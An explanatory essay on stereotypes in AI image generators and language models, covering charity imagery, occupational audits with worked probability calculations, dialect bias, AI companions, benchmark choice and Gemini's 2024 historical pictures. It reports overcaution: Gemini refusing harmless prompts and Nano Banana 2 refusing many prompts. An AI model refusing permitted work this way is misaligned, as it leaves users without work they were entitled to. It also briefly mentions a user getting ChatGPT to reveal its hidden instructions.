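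One estimate of upload volume partly supports Abela. The photographer Robert Kneschke estimated that contributors uploaded 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, a figure that Adobe disputes. If he is right, that is about 274,000 a day, and checking them all would take 274 reviewers each looking at 1,000 pictures a day. But a library also decides what its search page shows, and PetaPixel found that a Freepik search for "poverty" returned only AI images. Reviewing the first few hundred results for "poverty", "refugee" and "Africa" would take far fewer people than examining every upload.

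Charities have a much easier task, because each one needs only a handful of pictures for a campaign. An essay on the website redasadki.me attributes the problem entirely to a colonial attitude in the aid sector rather than to the software, and argues that critics should challenge the working cultures that approve such campaigns. This seems mostly right about responsibility, since nobody forced a charity to buy a picture of a starving child. It is less convincing about causes, because generators have made these pictures almost free and can add a stereotype even when the prompt is neutral.

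It is uncertain how common the practice is. Charity Digital reports that 16.4% of charities use AI-generated images, citing research by The Saltways, a company that makes films for charities. The company's founder says in Bracegirdle's *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk* that the research surveyed 116 professionals, so the percentage probably represents about 19 people. Bracegirdle (2026) writes in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone* that smaller organisations in particular were using such pictures regularly.

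Labels have not solved the problem for charities, just as a disclaimer did not solve it for BuzzFeed. In the East Anglia study, 85% of the images were suitably captioned as AI-generated, but the organisations still faced a backlash. Of more than 400 public comments, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI and 122 about the quality of the pictures, while only 80 discussed the cause. Even perfect captions would not resolve the researchers' objection to the content. *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (Civil Society, 2026) reports their finding that the pictures recreated "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability" instead of contesting them.

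Some AI campaigns have gone better. Benest praises Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope", which showed women with incurable breast cancer in the futures they imagined having with more time. Photographers, AI specialists and campaigners supervised such projects closely, which made them expensive. The women's ideas also determined what the pictures showed, so the people with most at stake had a say before publication.

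Donors seem to want staff to check appeals that use AI images. In a survey described in *Wise Giving Wednesday*, from the charity-monitoring site Give.org, 55% of participants said they would be less inclined to give to an appeal with AI images if no member of staff had verified its accuracy. But staff can verify little about a picture of an invented child. They can confirm that a drought is real and that the clothes are right for the region, but the people the picture represents should judge whether it is fair to them. The East Anglia researchers recommend that charities using AI images involve local communities in writing the prompts and let them approve the final pictures.

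## Stereotypes that show only across many outputs

The gun on BuzzFeed's South Sudanese Barbie was visible in a single picture, but other stereotypes show only across many. If an editor asks a generator for "a scientist" and gets a man in a lab coat, the picture is unobjectionable, since about half of scientists are men. If the same prompt produces a hundred men in a row, the pictures together present science as a male job, and that pattern reaches every newspaper, school and company that uses the generator.

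An output filter that scores each picture separately can't catch a stereotype that shows only across many pictures, and neither can an editor who approves one picture a week. Finding it requires an audit that compares each group's share of the pictures with a benchmark.

### What 20 pictures reveal

Official American figures put women at 48% of scientists. Suppose that a generator chose the sex of each scientist at random in that proportion. The chance of getting exactly k women in 20 pictures would be

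P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.48^k × 0.52^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k pictures out of 20. This gives about 0.000002 for no women, 0.00004 for one and 0.00034 for two. Added together, the chance of two women or fewer is about 4 in 10,000. An editor who gets that result can be fairly sure that the generator isn't drawing scientists in their real proportions.

The editor could have learned almost nothing from a single picture, because a fair generator draws a man 52% of the time. It would draw four men in a row 7% of the time. Detecting a milder skew takes a larger sample. A generator that makes 35% of its scientists women will typically draw seven in a batch of 20, and a fair one draws seven or fewer about 17% of the time. The calculation also assumes that somebody counts, and it doesn't cover whether people notice such patterns without counting.

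### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Researchers and journalists ran several audits of this kind in 2023. Bianchi and colleagues found that pictures of jobs from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion reflected historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found that generated pictures of about 150 occupations showed mostly white men. Nicoletti and Bass of Bloomberg made 300 pictures for each of 14 prompts, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026). In an article for Rest of World, Turk looked at how Midjourney depicted different nationalities.

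In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (September 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. They chose ten occupations that they classed as historically male, such as engineer and judge, and ten as historically female, such as nurse and librarian. For each occupation, they wrote five prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and made 20 pictures per prompt with each version. A face-analysis program called DeepFace then labelled the people in the 8,000 pictures as men or women.

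Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. The choice of jobs doesn't explain this, because the US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown used average just over 50% women across the 20 occupations. A generator that matched the real share in every job would have drawn about as many women as men. Even in the ten historically female occupations, 57.6% of the pictures showed men.

Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists, depending on the version. In images from Stable Diffusion XL, the third version tested, 31% of hair stylists were women, although the real figure is 92%. In images from version 2.1, 17% of teachers were women, compared with 74% in reality. So the generators overrepresented men even in jobs that women mostly do, which goes beyond copying an unequal workforce.

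The share of men did not fall steadily in newer versions. It was about the same in versions 1.5 (77.0%) and 2.1 (77.3%), rose to 81.0% in XL, and then fell to 70.1% in version 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown point out that XL is one of the most widely used versions, so many people have the most skewed one and may not know that a better one exists.

The improvement in 3 Medium was also concentrated in the historically female jobs, where men's share fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the historically male jobs it hardly moved, from about 96.5% to 95%, although men hold only about 80% of those jobs in reality. 3 Medium showed pilots as men more often than any earlier version did. The audit also measured how far each occupation was from an even split, in either direction, and 3 Medium, at 29.1 points, was no better than version 1.5, at 28.9.

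Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the newest version more than the oldest. The standard deviation of the male share across the five prompts rose from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, so an auditor who tries only one wording may get a misleading answer.

Gupta and Brown added a small test of a commercial generator, OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with one prompt and 20 pictures for each of five occupations. They report 68.5% men, though their figures for the five occupations average 70%. The Stable Diffusion versions produced 84.5% men in the same jobs, a difference they call small. Men made up 80% of GPT-image-1's programmers and 100% of its construction workers, but with only 20 pictures per job, most of the figures for single occupations could be off by about 20 points. Gupta and Brown also picked the five jobs after seeing where Stable Diffusion was most stereotyped, which makes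 any other generator look better.

They admit several other weaknesses. DeepFace was trained mainly on photographs and recognises only two genders, and one person checked its labels on only 50 pictures, agreeing with 48. The generators ran at default settings, which many users change. Some job titles match the official categories badly. "Cleaner" covers both janitors, who are about 29% women, and housekeepers, who are about 89%, while "scientist" combines physicists, at about 20% women, with psychologists, at about 75%. The researchers' hardware also couldn't run Stable Diffusion 3.5 or later. These weaknesses would not bring 76% down to 50%, but they make the figures for single occupations less certain.

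### Current commercial generators

Commercial products also have strong defaults, which differ between companies. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts, "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", and ran each prompt 400 times per model. Nano Banana drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, and GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6%. Software classed about 96% of the people from both models as white, and classed nobody in Nano Banana's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian.

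OpenAI's generator was also very sensitive to wording. The prompt "a human being" produced a man 99.2% of the time, while "someone" produced a woman 72.5% of the time. A company that switched suppliers to get rid of one stereotype could easily end up with the opposite one. Mixing the two products wouldn't help much either, because it would balance the sexes but leave nearly everyone white.

Mucher and colleagues tested race with 150 prompts, each repeated 100 times on three generators. The prompts named a job, a place or a surname, as in "A person from Baltimore", so that US census figures could serve as the benchmark. They summed up the mismatch as a total variation distance:

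TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

If a city is 60% white, 30% Black and 10% Asian in the census, but the people in the generated pictures are 90%, 5% and 5%, the differences are 30, 25 and 5 points. Half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. On this measure, Google's Imagen 4 Fast and the German generator Flux Schnell both averaged about 0.31, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 averaged 0.45.

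All three generators drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast drew a smaller share than the census reports for every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones, so a single score can leave out a lot. Another AI system labeled the images. It agreed substantially with two human raters overall (an average kappa of 0.715) but much less for Hispanic people.

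Some patterns involve how people look rather than who appears. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Their prompts named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. The top-ranked group differed across three automatic measures of attractiveness, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked in the bottom three on all three measures.

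Such measures may favour white faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On the two main measures, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. Bias in the measures therefore explains only part of the gap in the generated pictures, which a reviewer could not have found by looking at a single face.

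### White volunteers and Black children

In December 2025, Google's newer generator Nano Banana Pro showed a similar pattern, drawing white women among Black children in response to prompts about aid. Some aid workers are white women, so a single picture like this could be accurate. But when this is the usual result, the pictures together suggest that white people give help and Black people need it.

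Alenichev and colleagues had already got "white saviour" pictures from Midjourney with the prompt that produced the elephant. They blame decades of photographs from charities and volunteer tourism, and say they found real examples of the same clichés online in less than a minute. They think correcting the training data would bring only short-term comfort, because the real pictures and the history behind them would remain.

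For AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, a journalist asked three image generators in 2023 for pictures of a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo hospital. None produced a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. The article acknowledges that not every Ghanaian doctor is dark-skinned and not every child in Oslo is fair, but reasonably says that 16 pictures should include at least one such pair.

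Users can ask for more variety, with mixed results. In the pilot study *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), prompts that asked for diversity changed Imagen 4.0's pictures a lot and DALL-E 3's only a little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group of people with another. Google had a related problem in 2024 with Gemini's historical pictures.

### The same sentence in two dialects

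The same kind of pattern can be hidden in text. If a language model describes a job applicant as careless, a reviewer may see nothing wrong, because some applicants are careless. To see the prejudice, the reviewer would have to compare that description with how the model describes the same applicant writing in another dialect.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adapting a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study instead used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. The tweets never mentioned race. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy".

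They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model would continue with a given adjective. The basic comparison is a ratio:

log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. A positive average over many texts means the model links the word with the dialect. The researchers got similar results with unpaired tweets, which make the test less strict but closer to real life.

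Across 12 versions of five language models, the adjectives most strongly linked with African American English resembled the stereotypes that white American students reported in 1933, such as "ignorant" and "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives.

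Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans as a named group improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of human feedback. But the result fits the way the training works, because raters can recognise an openly racist answer, while someone who sees one answer about one writer has nothing to compare it with. The researchers add that common sets of training examples contain nothing that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

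*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) looked for a mechanism behind such stereotypes in Meta's Llama 3. After safety training, the model's agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the rate at which it linked "black" with guilt, weapons and negative words in word-association tests rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The researchers found that the trained model processed an ambiguous "black" as a colour, which probably failed to trigger its safeguards against racism. This also makes the result harder to interpret than those of the dialect tests, since linking a revolver with the colour black isn't necessarily a racial stereotype.

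Newer models still show racial stereotypes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. Every model was less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English, by an average of 77 percentage points. Part of that gap may reflect the conventions of office writing, but those conventions don't justify rating the writers as less intelligent, as 16 models did. Eighteen models also rated the dialect texts as more toxic, so a filter built on such a model could send harmless messages to human reviewers because of their grammar.

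With names, however, Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more employable than people with typically white names. He suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that outsiders most often test for. Someone who audited only names and hiring might conclude that the problem was solved.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that the bias grows when a model rates both versions of a tweet together. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger than when it rated them separately. Naming the dialect in these side-by-side ratings often increased the bias, which conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are more positive when race is explicit. Although comparing outputs side by side helps a human auditor see unequal treatment,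 asking a model to rank two writers this way seems to increase it.

### AI companions with an assigned race

Companies also sell AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, and some have an assigned race. A few are obvious caricatures, and one conversation was enough to see this in Meta's character Liv. Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two", talked about her mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Meta withdrew her after her posts spread in 2025.

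Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, looked for less obvious differences. They told three language models to play people with 300 different combinations of race, gender, income and age, and to fill in two standard psychological questionnaires three times as each person. One questionnaire measures aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, and the other measures submissive behaviour on a scale from 16 to 80. The prompt stated the person's race but didn't ask for a particular personality.

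Asian men scored 5 to 12 points higher on submissiveness than otherwise identical white men in all three models. Aggression scores varied more between models. In Ministral-14B, a French model, Indigenous men scored 32.5 points higher than white men, Hispanic men 24.6 and Black men 21.3. The order was the same in the Chinese model Qwen 3.5-9B, but the gaps were much smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference in aggression between white men and any of these groups, but it portrayed Asian men as less aggressive and poorer people as considerably more aggressive. Its developers may have addressed the best-known racial stereotype but not the one about class.

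The scores come from questionnaires, so they don't prove that a companion would behave this way in a chat. If it did, its user would be unlikely to notice. Someone with a meek Asian companion sees only that one character, and doesn't know how the same model would have portrayed a white one.

Users also disagree about what they want. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use AI companions, and some disliked open references to race but still expected culturally distinctive answers. The researchers describe two ideas of fairness, one in which a system behaves identically for every group and another in which its behaviour varies between groups. The first may mean that every companion acts like a white American, and the second can lead to stereotyping.

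### The dispute over the right baseline

Auditors can't judge whether a group appears too rarely without a benchmark for how often it should appear. The three main benchmarks researchers use are the actual workforce or population, equal shares, and the user's own setting. The choice of benchmark can reverse the result, as it does in Gupta and Brown's figures for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Women in pictures | Gap from workforce (points) | Gap from equal shares (points) |
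|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4% | 0% | 4 | 50 |
| Firefighter | 8% | 0% | 8 | 50 |
| Programmer | 22% | 0% | 22 | 50 |
| Nurse | 87% | 58% | 29 | 8 |
| Cleaner | 46% | 8% | 38 | 42 |

Nurses are the best result in the table when measured against equal shares, but the second worst when measured against the workforce. The same change of benchmark moves construction workers from among the worst to the best. The benchmark also affects how likely a fair draw of 20 firefighter pictures is to contain no women. The probability is about 19% if women are 8% of firefighters, but about one in a million if they should be half.

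Anyone can look up workforce figures, and a generator that departs from them gives a false picture of the world. But an accurate picture can repeat past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues note that only 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a child who asked an accurate generator for 20 lawyers would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no Black lawyers. The figures also depend on how an occupation is defined. If "scientist" means physicist, the probability of two or fewer women in 20 pictures rises from 4 in 10,000 to about 21%.

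Using equal shares avoids assuming that the future will resemble the past, and suits a poster that tells children which careers are open to them. Equal shares would be misleading in a report on why so few women become firefighters. They are also hard to define for race, since somebody has to decide which groups count and whether each should get the same share. They raise a legal problem in the United States, where the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional". Mucher and colleagues warn that a public body could be compelling speech if it required AI companies to meet racial quotas in pictures. Their audit therefore reports the gaps and lets the generator's buyer choose the target.

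Matching images to the user's location seems a sensible compromise, because a hospital leaflet in Lagos shouldn't look like one from Oslo. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew too many Asian people compared with the US population, but its pictures were closer to the world's population. But adapting images to a place takes more than knowing where the user is. When AlgorithmWatch asked Adobe's Firefly for a presidential candidate giving a speech in the street, Firefly changed the flags and backgrounds for Spain and Germany but kept the look of an American campaign, even though Spain is a monarchy and German citizens don't elect their president.

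No single baseline suits every use, so an organisation should choose one for each job before anyone looks at the pictures. Afterwards, it is too easy to pick a baseline that makes them look acceptable. A newspaper could use national figures for a story about the labour market, and a school could use equal shares for a careers page. Either could then keep a count of who has appeared in its last 50 pictures, so that an editor who sees only one at a time can compare it with the others.

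## Gemini's historical pictures and the missing social context

When an image generator draws mostly white people, the quickest correction is to instruct it to vary the people it draws. Google designed its chatbot, Gemini, to show a variety of people, and in February 2024 it drew Black soldiers in the Nazi-era German army.

### What Gemini drew and how Google explained it

Google gave Gemini the ability to draw people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, X users were posting its pictures of Vikings, popes, America's founding fathers and German soldiers in 1943. The people in them were almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations or otherwise non-white, according to Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. One user who asked for the King of England got a middle-aged white man, a young Black woman, a young Asian man and a drawing of Charles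 III. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users were also angry because Gemini apparently refused to draw white people.

Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

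The same user could run into both faults. Gemini might have refused someone who got an Asian Viking and then asked for a white one, although Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce that image.

Conservative commentators took the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda at Google, while Phan blames a brittle technical fix. Raghavan's account partly supports the commentators, because Google had deliberately pushed for variety, but it gives no sign that anyone wanted to rewrite history. The company also had little to gain from pictures it called "embarrassing and wrong".

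Users were probably the first people to see these pictures, as with most chatbot output. The mistake was visible in a single picture, so it was much easier to find than a shortage of women among a hundred scientists. One tester with one historical prompt could have found it before the launch. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature came back but did not explain why earlier tests had missed the problem.

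Gemini's ability to generate images of people returned in August 2024 with a new image generator, Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, starting in English, and mentioned better evaluation sets and more red teaming. Gemini would still not draw photorealistic identifiable individuals, children or excessively violent scenes. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, later found the feature on some free American accounts. Ryan dates that change to February 2025, a year after the pause.

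### How prompt rewriting works

Phan suspects that Gemini used prompt rewriting, in which software changes the user's request before it reaches the image generator. She acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows for certain, and Raghavan's word "tuning" could also mean further training. OpenAI has described the method in its own products. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, from July 2022, announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. With DALL·E 3, a year later, ChatGPT wrote the image generator's prompts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people.

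Suppose that a teacher types "four German soldiers in 1943" for a history worksheet.

1. A language model receives the request together with the developer's standing instructions, which the teacher can't see. One instruction is to give each person a gender and an ethnic origin if the user hasn't.
2. The request names neither, so the model writes a longer one: "a Black man, a South Asian woman, a white man and a Hispanic man in German army uniform, 1943, on a village street".
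3. The image generator receives only the longer text. It has no way to tell which words came from the teacher, and it draws all of them.
4. An output filter checks the picture for gore, nudity and hate symbols, finds none and lets it through.

Every component has worked as its developers intended, and the picture perfectly matches the prompt that the image generator received.

In an essay on an Oxford AI ethics site, Conitzer and Leben print real instructions of this kind, which Leben got ChatGPT to reveal in December 2023. ChatGPT had to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" and choose among descents with equal probability. The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Since "Caucasian" and "White" are both on the list, a random choice among the six would make a person white one time in three, and a group of four would be all white with a probability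 of (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%. The rules also required choices "grounded in reality", which should have excluded a mixed unit of Nazi-era soldiers, but they didn't specify which instruction took priority. A month later, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed the diversity rule, for unknown reasons.

For a picture of doctors, such a rule counters the stereotype that doctors are white men. When applied to the army of a regime that persecuted people because of their race, it puts members of the persecuted groups in the persecutors' uniform and hides the racism. Similarly, a mixed group of founding fathers makes a country that allowed slavery look inclusive. Race is part of the subject in these historical scenes, but the rule treats it as a detail the user left out.

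*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured how adding diversity affects the accuracy of pictures of historical events. Two methods of adding it reduced the accuracy of the people's demographics by 11.03% on average.

Rewriting can also alter things that have nothing to do with race. In one of OpenAI's examples, rewriting a request about tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, and that its bias analysis "does not explore context of use".

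Developers can now inspect some of this rewriting. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's developer interfaces still revises image prompts automatically but returns the revised text. An editor who compared the two versions would see where a detail such as the South Asian woman in the German army came from.

### What models know about social norms

Most of the evidence suggests that AI models know how people expect each other to behave, at least in the United States. This counts against the common explanation that such failures happen because AI lacks social context, if "social context" means knowledge of those expectations.

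Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate some of these were, from 0 to 9, and asked language models to predict the average rating. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant did. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of the participants.

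The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models had to predict what a group would say. The models also shared some mistakes. People rated reading in church at about 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, perhaps because it treated reading as a private distraction when churchgoers read hymns and prayers together. Across all 555 scenarios, when one model's rating was too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. If a company uses one model to check another's output, both may therefore miss the same problem.

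The results are much worse for differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also predicted poorly which societies would be stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary activities such as talking or reading a newspaper, possibly because people write more about behaviour they find vulgar.

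When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own portrayal of the United States. For the fourth, that portrayal was the second closest match. The answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey, so a user who doesn't mention a country may get advice based on a rough impression of America.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of the respondents were students, though limiting the comparison to students made almost no difference. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts failed to bring it out. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whose respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, when prompted in either English or Arabic.

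Predicting whether people will disapprove is also easier than predicting what they will do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that most of the commercial models it tested rated the appropriateness of behaviour much as people did. But language models predicted more punishment and intervention by onlookers than people did, and their answers varied less than people's.

### Recognising a stereotype and producing it anyway

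A model can label a pattern a harmful stereotype and still produce it in its own writing. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) had 17 language models write short stories about people with one fixed characteristic, such as an engineer on the way to a job interview, and left the other details open. It counted which characteristics appeared together, then described each model's patterns to it and asked whether they were harmful stereotypes. For gender, religion and field of work, many models answered that patterns from their own stories were.

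Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that developers have trained models to judge bias better than to avoid it. Part of the gap could also come from a difference between the tasks. A question that asks a model to judge bias states the whole pattern in a sentence, but a model that writes about John, a 35-year-old civil engineer, is writing a single story with nothing wrong in it. The tests covered three European languages and left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and might do better.

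In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025), four language models gave Arabs the stereotyped part in debates about terrorism more than 89% of the time in widely used languages, compared with 20% if the group were chosen at random. This is weaker evidence because the prompt asked for an expert from a "stereotyped region", so a model could have been reporting a prejudice it recognised. The researchers reply that the models did more than fill in a label, since they also wrote detailed arguments to justify the choice.

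Frequent patterns in the training text can influence an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave nine models sentences about a person that mentioned something associated with one gender, then asked for the person's likely gender. In some sentences the person had nothing to do with the thing mentioned, as in the invented example of someone walking past a ballet school. In these sentences, concepts associated with women still raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the concepts, the effect was 73% as large as when the person was actively involved.

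The same tendency toward stereotypes can override an explicit request for a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of each scene: one that left a characteristic open, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. The Chinese generator Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man every time the prompt asked for "a woman mover". In scenes where the open prompts had always produced the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite.

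Dai and colleagues chose scenes in which Qwen-Image already tended towards the stereotype, so these figures overstate the problem for an average prompt. But the gap between the two kinds of request also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the open prompts in 99.6% of its pictures and still had the highest average stereotype score of the four generators tested. A system can therefore follow instructions very well and still use stereotypes for details the prompt leaves open. Recent commercial generators are also more biased when they draw comics and storyboards than when they make photographs, according to *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026).

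Part of the problem may be that many systems join a capable language model to a separate image generator, and little of the language model's reasoning reaches the generator. *GIR-Bench* (2025) describes a model that could draw the Charging Bull statue when the prompt named it, but not when it had to infer which statue the prompt meant, even though it could solve the puzzle in text. The study notes that developers had optimised the image generator for visual quality rather than for following logic.

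OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o so that, in its words, the system "can use everything it knows". Balestrio's audit of the later GPT Image 1.5 showed that the defaults remained strong. The gap between understanding and generation may shrink as models improve. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that it was smaller among the most capable systems than among moderately capable ones.

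### What the prompt leaves out

Even a generator that correctly applied every country's norms would have only the words and files it received. A theatre staging *Hamilton*, a musical in which mostly non-white actors play the founding fathers, might want the picture that a history teacher would reject. Both could type "the founding fathers signing the Constitution", and that prompt would not indicate which picture is right.

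People rarely state such things because their colleagues already know them. A teacher who asks an illustrator for a worksheet picture doesn't add that the soldiers should look like real soldiers, or that some pupils' great-grandparents died in the camps. The illustrator knows the picture is for a school and can ask about anything unclear, whereas a generator usually fills in missing details without asking.

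Where a text appears also matters. Much of the offence caused by the *Los Angeles Times* note about the Ku Klux Klan came from the heading above it. To avoid that mistake, an AI tool needs information about the finished page as well as the subject.

Companies have started to give generators more information about the user. In 2026 Google offered pictures based on a person's Gmail, Google Photos and other data, first to subscribers and then, as The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini’s personalized image generation free for all US users* reports, to everyone eligible in the United States. This may help someone make a birthday card, but it gives the generator much less information about the strangers who will see a charity's poster, and it requires users to share a lot of private information.

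### Matching the remedy to the cause

A model can produce the same offensive picture because it lacks knowledge, because it lacks information about the situation, or because its training target was badly chosen. A tester can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

For the teacher's soldiers, the tester could first ask the language model, in text, who served in the German army in 1943. A wrong answer suggests missing knowledge, in which case the developer needs better training data, a reference source the system can consult, or advice from people who know the subject. A right answer is weaker evidence about the image generator, because knowledge available in one form may be missing in the other. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that a model made over seven times as many factual errors when it described artworks in text as when it drew them.

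If the answer is right, the tester can add the purpose to the prompt, such as "for a school history lesson, historically accurate". If that corrects the picture, the original prompt lacked information about the situation. The product could ask the user about the purpose when it would change the picture, or an organisation could attach a short description of the audience to every request. Neither helps with an event from last night that nobody thought to mention, so a person who knows the audience still has to check the picture before publication.

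If the picture is still wrong, the tester should read the rewritten prompt, or switch the rewriting off if possible. If the rewrite is bad, the rule behind it needs to be improved. If the prompt is sound but the picture doesn't match it, the fault lies in the image generator or in its connection to the language model. Having the system write out its reasoning before it draws can help. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes how this lets the language part solve the problem first and guide the image explicitly. Supplying facts can also help. In the *Factuality Tax* experiments, adding historical information to the instructions improved the accuracy of the depicted racial groups by over 22%.

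Google's explanation suggests that Gemini's developers chose the wrong goal when they tuned it. They wanted pictures of a variety of people and got them, and more history books in the training data would not have changed what the tuning rewarded. OpenAI's 2022 test had a similar weakness. The company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but a picture of racially diverse Nazi soldiers would also have counted as a success on that measure.

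A better test would include scenes where variety is wrong. Suppose it has 100 prompts like "a doctor" and 100 like "a German soldier in 1943". A generator that always varies the people would pass half, and so would one that never varies them. Only a generator that distinguishes the two kinds of scene could score much above 50%. Developers could train generators to make this distinction by asking raters whether the people suit the scene, not only whether they are diverse.

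Excessive caution needs a separate test, because a system that refuses every difficult prompt would pass a test for offensive pictures. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the open prompts in Dai and colleagues' study. Most of the refused prompts concerned race, religion or profession. This pattern resembles Gemini's second fault, but those categories make up about two-thirds of the benchmark, so the refusals may have had other causes.

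OpenAI now uses a reasoning model for the last automatic check in ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the check could in principle detect a Black Nazi soldier. But the model would need a rule about historical accuracy, and OpenAI's published results have no category for it.

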